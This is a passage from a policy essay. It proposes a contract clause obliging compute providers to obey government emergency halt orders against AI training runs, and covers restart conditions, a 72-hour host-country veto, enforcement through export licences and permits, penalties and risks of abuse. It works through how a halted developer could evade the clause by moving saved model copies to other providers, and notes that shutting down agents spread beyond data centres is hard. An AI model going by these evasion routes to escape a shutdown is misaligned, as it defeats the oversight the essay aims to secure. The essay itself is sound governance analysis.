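Perez recommends that an emergency order give reasons, expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that the order is necessary, and state the conditions for restarting and who may certify that the company has met them. The June order against Anthropic shows why stating restart conditions is useful. Access came back in stages, after Anthropic trained a classifier (a program that screens requests) to block the jailbreak that had worried the government. Under the draft clause, the authority would have to state such a condition within 72 hours.

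The host country may object only after the first 72 hours. This combines the automatic effect of the EU's 2001 directive with the veto in Britain's recognition statute. If the veto applied from the start, officials in every host country would have to decide immediately, even on a Friday night. Without any veto, governments would be agreeing to let foreign officials close data centres on their territory indefinitely. A host government could still pass a law forbidding compliance during the first 72 hours, and that law would override the contract.

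The ban on moving work needs the most careful wording. In *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, the Institute for Law & AI describes how the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 prohibited placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then planned a missile that would come down before completing a full orbit. A developer could similarly evade a ban on continuing "the training run" by loading the saved model elsewhere, changing a few settings and calling it a new run. The ban should therefore cover any training that starts from the halted model or a copy of it.

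### Orders to carry on and orders to stop

A bank stay requires counterparties to carry on with their contracts and not exercise their termination rights. A bail-in requires even less of a creditor, because it changes a number in a ledger. A halt order, however, requires a compute provider to take physical action against a customer that is paying its bills.

Timing matters much more for a halt order than for a bank resolution. Britain recognised PrivatBank's bail-in more than four years late, and PrivatBank still escaped the debts. If a fund terminates a swap despite a stay, a court can later make it pay what the swap was worth. But if a provider ignores a halt order and the training run finishes, no judgment can undo the training. The developer has the model and may already have copied it. The clause therefore has to make the provider act within hours, before any judge hears the case.

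A counterparty can also obey a stay by doing nothing, while a halt requires equipment and trained staff on duty at any hour. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) see no technological hurdles to restricting computing at the data centre level, through measures such as switching off chips or limiting the connections between them. They rate controls built into the chips, and software that monitors what the chips are doing, as low in readiness, meaning that there are no working prototypes. The draft clause depends on the data centre controls, so existing technology should be adequate if the provider knows which machines to stop.

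Stopping a system that is already in use is harder. Perez lists six places where someone could interrupt an AI agent, including the model, the program that gives it tools, the servers for each, the chips and the power supply. Different companies often control them. If a compute provider stops the model's servers, the agent's program may still be running elsewhere on instructions it has already received, and the provider cannot recall a sent message or a completed payment. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown fairly straightforward while a system is confined to data centres, but are unsure it is technically possible once copies have spread to personal computers. The clause is therefore better suited to training runs, which usually take place on known chips.

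A halt also affects the other party's income more than a stay does. During a stay, a bank still pays its counterparties what it owes them, but during a halt, a compute provider loses revenue after the first 72 hours and may also lose the customer.

### A training run in three countries

Suppose a developer is training a model on 100,000 rented chips: 50,000 in Virginia, 30,000 in Norway and 20,000 in Malaysia. The run has 60 days left at full capacity. At 8pm on a Friday, Germany orders a halt. The providers in Virginia and Norway have signed the clause, and the one in Malaysia has not. The example assumes that training speed is proportional to the number of chips, although coordinating sites so far apart would be difficult in practice.

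By 10pm, 80 percent of the chips have stopped. This probably interrupts the whole run, because the three sites are working on one model. But if the developer has a recent saved copy, its engineers might restart on the Malaysian chips within a few days. At 20 percent of the original speed, the remaining 60 days of work would take 300 days.

The result depends heavily on which providers have signed:

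| Providers that have signed | Capacity that stops | Capacity that can continue | Time to finish if the halt lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 100% | 0% | The run stops. |
| Virginia and Norway | 80% | 20% | 300 days |
| Virginia only | 50% | 50% | 120 days |
| Norway only | 30% | 70% | 86 days |
| Malaysia only | 20% | 80% | 75 days |

These figures exclude any replacement chips. A 10-terabyte saved copy of the model can be transferred over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours, but finding somewhere to run it takes longer. According to Morgan Lewis' *Contracting for Cloud Computing Capacity* (2026), demand for AI has strained the supply of specialised processors and of capacity in particular regions. Rules on where data must stay can also prevent a customer from switching regions, according to the firm's *Navigating Cloud Computing Contracts* (2026).

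Suppose the developer nevertheless rents 40,000 more chips after two weeks, from providers that have not signed. By then the Malaysian site has done the equivalent of 2.8 days of full-speed training. With 60 percent of its original capacity, the developer needs another 95 days, so the run finishes 109 days after the order instead of 60, a delay of seven weeks.

The new providers might not realise what they were running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a customer refused by one provider can split its work across several providers or countries, and that each provider's billing records show only its own share. Software can try to recognise AI training from patterns of use, but nobody has systematically tested how well this works when the customer is disguising the work.

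The ban on moving work is meant to close this gap. If the developer continued in Malaysia, it would break its contracts in Virginia and Norway, even though the Malaysian provider had promised nothing. Over the first 17 days (the initial 72 hours and one confirmation), it would gain only 3.4 days' worth of full-speed training. It would also risk losing 80 percent of its computing for much longer, which outweighs that gain when 60 days of work remain.

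But if only three days of work were left, the Malaysian chips could finish the model in 15 days, before the 17 days were over. The developer might then decide that the finished model was worth more than its contracts. The ban is therefore weakest near the end of training, when stopping the run may matter most. An authority that suspected a problem would have to act early or persuade the Malaysian provider to cooperate.

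### Who could make providers sign

A provider that refuses to sign can win customers from those that have signed, so voluntary adoption would probably leave gaps. Perez recalls the companies that worked together to contain Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in 2008. One participant said the group couldn't force its members to do anything, "because they'd quit". Bank regulators avoided this problem by barring the dealers they license from trading without stay clauses. Governments have at least three ways to put similar pressure on compute providers.

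Chip export licences are the most powerful. Since 19 November 2026, the United States has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for some users with American parent companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions (BIS, 2026).

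The rule makes a licence depend on whom a data centre serves, though it concerns China's access to chips rather than dangerous AI. Licences can also require promises. Since January 2026, applicants seeking to send certain chips to China have had to supply certifications before officials will review their applications case by case, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. The Commerce Department could similarly ask the Malaysian provider to certify that it had signed the halt clause.

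This would affect new chips more than old ones. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that when the department tightened its policy on chips for Chinese companies abroad, it did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had. A provider that needed no more chips could refuse to sign. The American government would also decide whose orders the clause covered, and it might see no reason to help Germany stop a run in Virginia.

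Many more governments can use data centre permits. Norway could require the clause as a condition of planning permission or a grid connection. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that large training runs have a distinctive pattern of sustained high power use, so Norway could check compliance partly by monitoring electricity use. A permit condition would be easiest to impose on new data centres. Applying it to existing ones would probably require legislation, and a country competing for investment might not want to act alone.

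Governments have influence over the companies they buy from. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, has drafted a contract clause on AI that would override suppliers' standard terms. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* says it would make contractors responsible for the compliance of the AI companies whose systems they use. The government could also suspend use of a system that broke the rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government*. The draft mainly concerns government data and political neutrality, but a halt clause could pass along the supply chain in the same way, though it would not affect a provider with no government business.

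Any of these methods would be easier to use if a few companies supplied most of the computing. This may be true in Europe, where three non-EU companies dominate the cloud market, but the European Commission's estimate covers all cloud services, and AI training may be divided differently. Individual contracts can be very large. Anthropic's first lease from SpaceX covered more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and 300 megawatts of capacity, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). A clause in that contract would cover more than twice as many chips as the three-country example. Regulators might need only a few signatures to cover most of the rented computing used for the largest models, but a halted developer would go to the smaller providers left out.

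### Developers that own their data centres

A developer that trains on its own chips has no compute contract to put the clause in, which is a serious gap. When SpaceX leased the Memphis data centre to Anthropic, SpaceX's own AI business kept training on a separate supercomputer, Colossus 2. If the clause made renting chips riskier, owning them would also become more attractive.

Governments could cover some of these developers through permits, since a condition on a building applies to whoever uses it. They could also attach the condition to the chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues include "offline licensing" in their plan for a global pause on large training runs, and related proposals describe chips that stop unless a manufacturer or regulator renews their authorisation. This would reverse the usual arrangement, because the authority could halt a run by withholding a renewal. But Barnett and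 colleagues rate the readiness of controls built into chips as low, so for now legislation would have to cover these developers. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that would have required operators of some computing clusters to be able to shut them down, but the governor vetoed it.

### When a government supports the project

The clause does little if the host government wants the training to continue. If Malaysia considered the model a national project, it could forbid its providers to obey Germany's halt order, and that prohibition would override the contract. A milder version of this conflict exists in banking, where a host authority may refuse to recognize a bail-in that would harm its own economy. But a host usually has some interest in an orderly bank failure, whereas a government racing to build a powerful AI system may see a foreign halt order as an attack.

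Contracts offer no good answer to this. The clause could stop the project from renting chips in countries that had agreed to enforce it, which might slow the work. Stopping the work completely would require diplomacy or control over the chip supply. *What Should be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, finds strong benefits from international oversight of compute providers and considers, among other factors, companies moving to countries with looser rules. That is a good argument for governments to cooperate, but it may not persuade a government that has decided to win a race.

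### Damages and penalties

Another objection is that courts usually award money for a broken contract, but money does not stop a training run. The draft clause partly avoids this problem because its main purpose is to protect a provider that obeys a halt order. The waiver lets the provider turn off the machines and leaves the customer free to challenge the order elsewhere.

The provider may still prefer to disobey and keep its revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, the bill before the US Congress, sets a maximum penalty of $20 million a day, which is less than half of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX each day. A similar penalty on compute suppliers would be too small to deter disobedience under the largest contracts. A better penalty would be a multiple of the customer's daily fee, imposed by the provider's own regulator. A German authority would struggle to collect a fine in Virginia, but an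 American regulator could fine the provider for breaking a condition of its licence.

### Public policy

A court might refuse to enforce the clause if the result offended local public policy. The waiver could fail if the halted system was helping to run a hospital and patients died, since many legal systems limit how far a company can exclude liability for physical harm. A French judge might also object to a clause that let a foreign official interrupt a service without any French decision.

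The 72-hour limit and the host authority's right to object should reduce the second risk. To reduce the first, the clause should not cover claims by injured people, who never signed it, and should require essential services to have a backup before they can depend on a covered system. The AI Kill Switch Act would have officials consider requiring companies to be able to transfer dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version of the system. These problems are unlikely to arise when a provider suspends a training run, because patients and customers don't normally depend on an unfinished model, which is another reason to start with training.

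### Abuse of the power

A listed authority could use the clause to hurt a foreign competitor or punish a company for its politics. A mistaken 72-hour halt could cost a customer the size of Anthropic $123 million, and would do more damage just before a product launch. The June order, which singled out foreign nationals, gave other governments reason to worry.

The requirement for equal treatment would have excluded the June order from the clause. Chavez recommends that the United States also name the legal authority it is using whenever it cuts off an ally, so that it cannot present the decision as the provider's own. Chavez also recommends trying lesser steps, such as slowing a service, before ending it. Allies have won some control over American powers before. After *The New York Times* revealed in 2006 that the Treasury was taking European data from SWIFT, the international payments messaging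 network, allied governments obtained changes that included European oversight of each request. A joint panel could similarly examine halt orders and remove from the schedule any authority that misused them.

An authority could let an order expire after 72 hours and issue another the next morning, so the clause should also treat a new order based on the same facts as a confirmation, which requires reasons and gives the host authority a chance to object. The clause would still not prevent the first three days of an abusive halt. Preventing that would require a review before the machines stopped, and a developer with only hours of training left could use the delay to finish.
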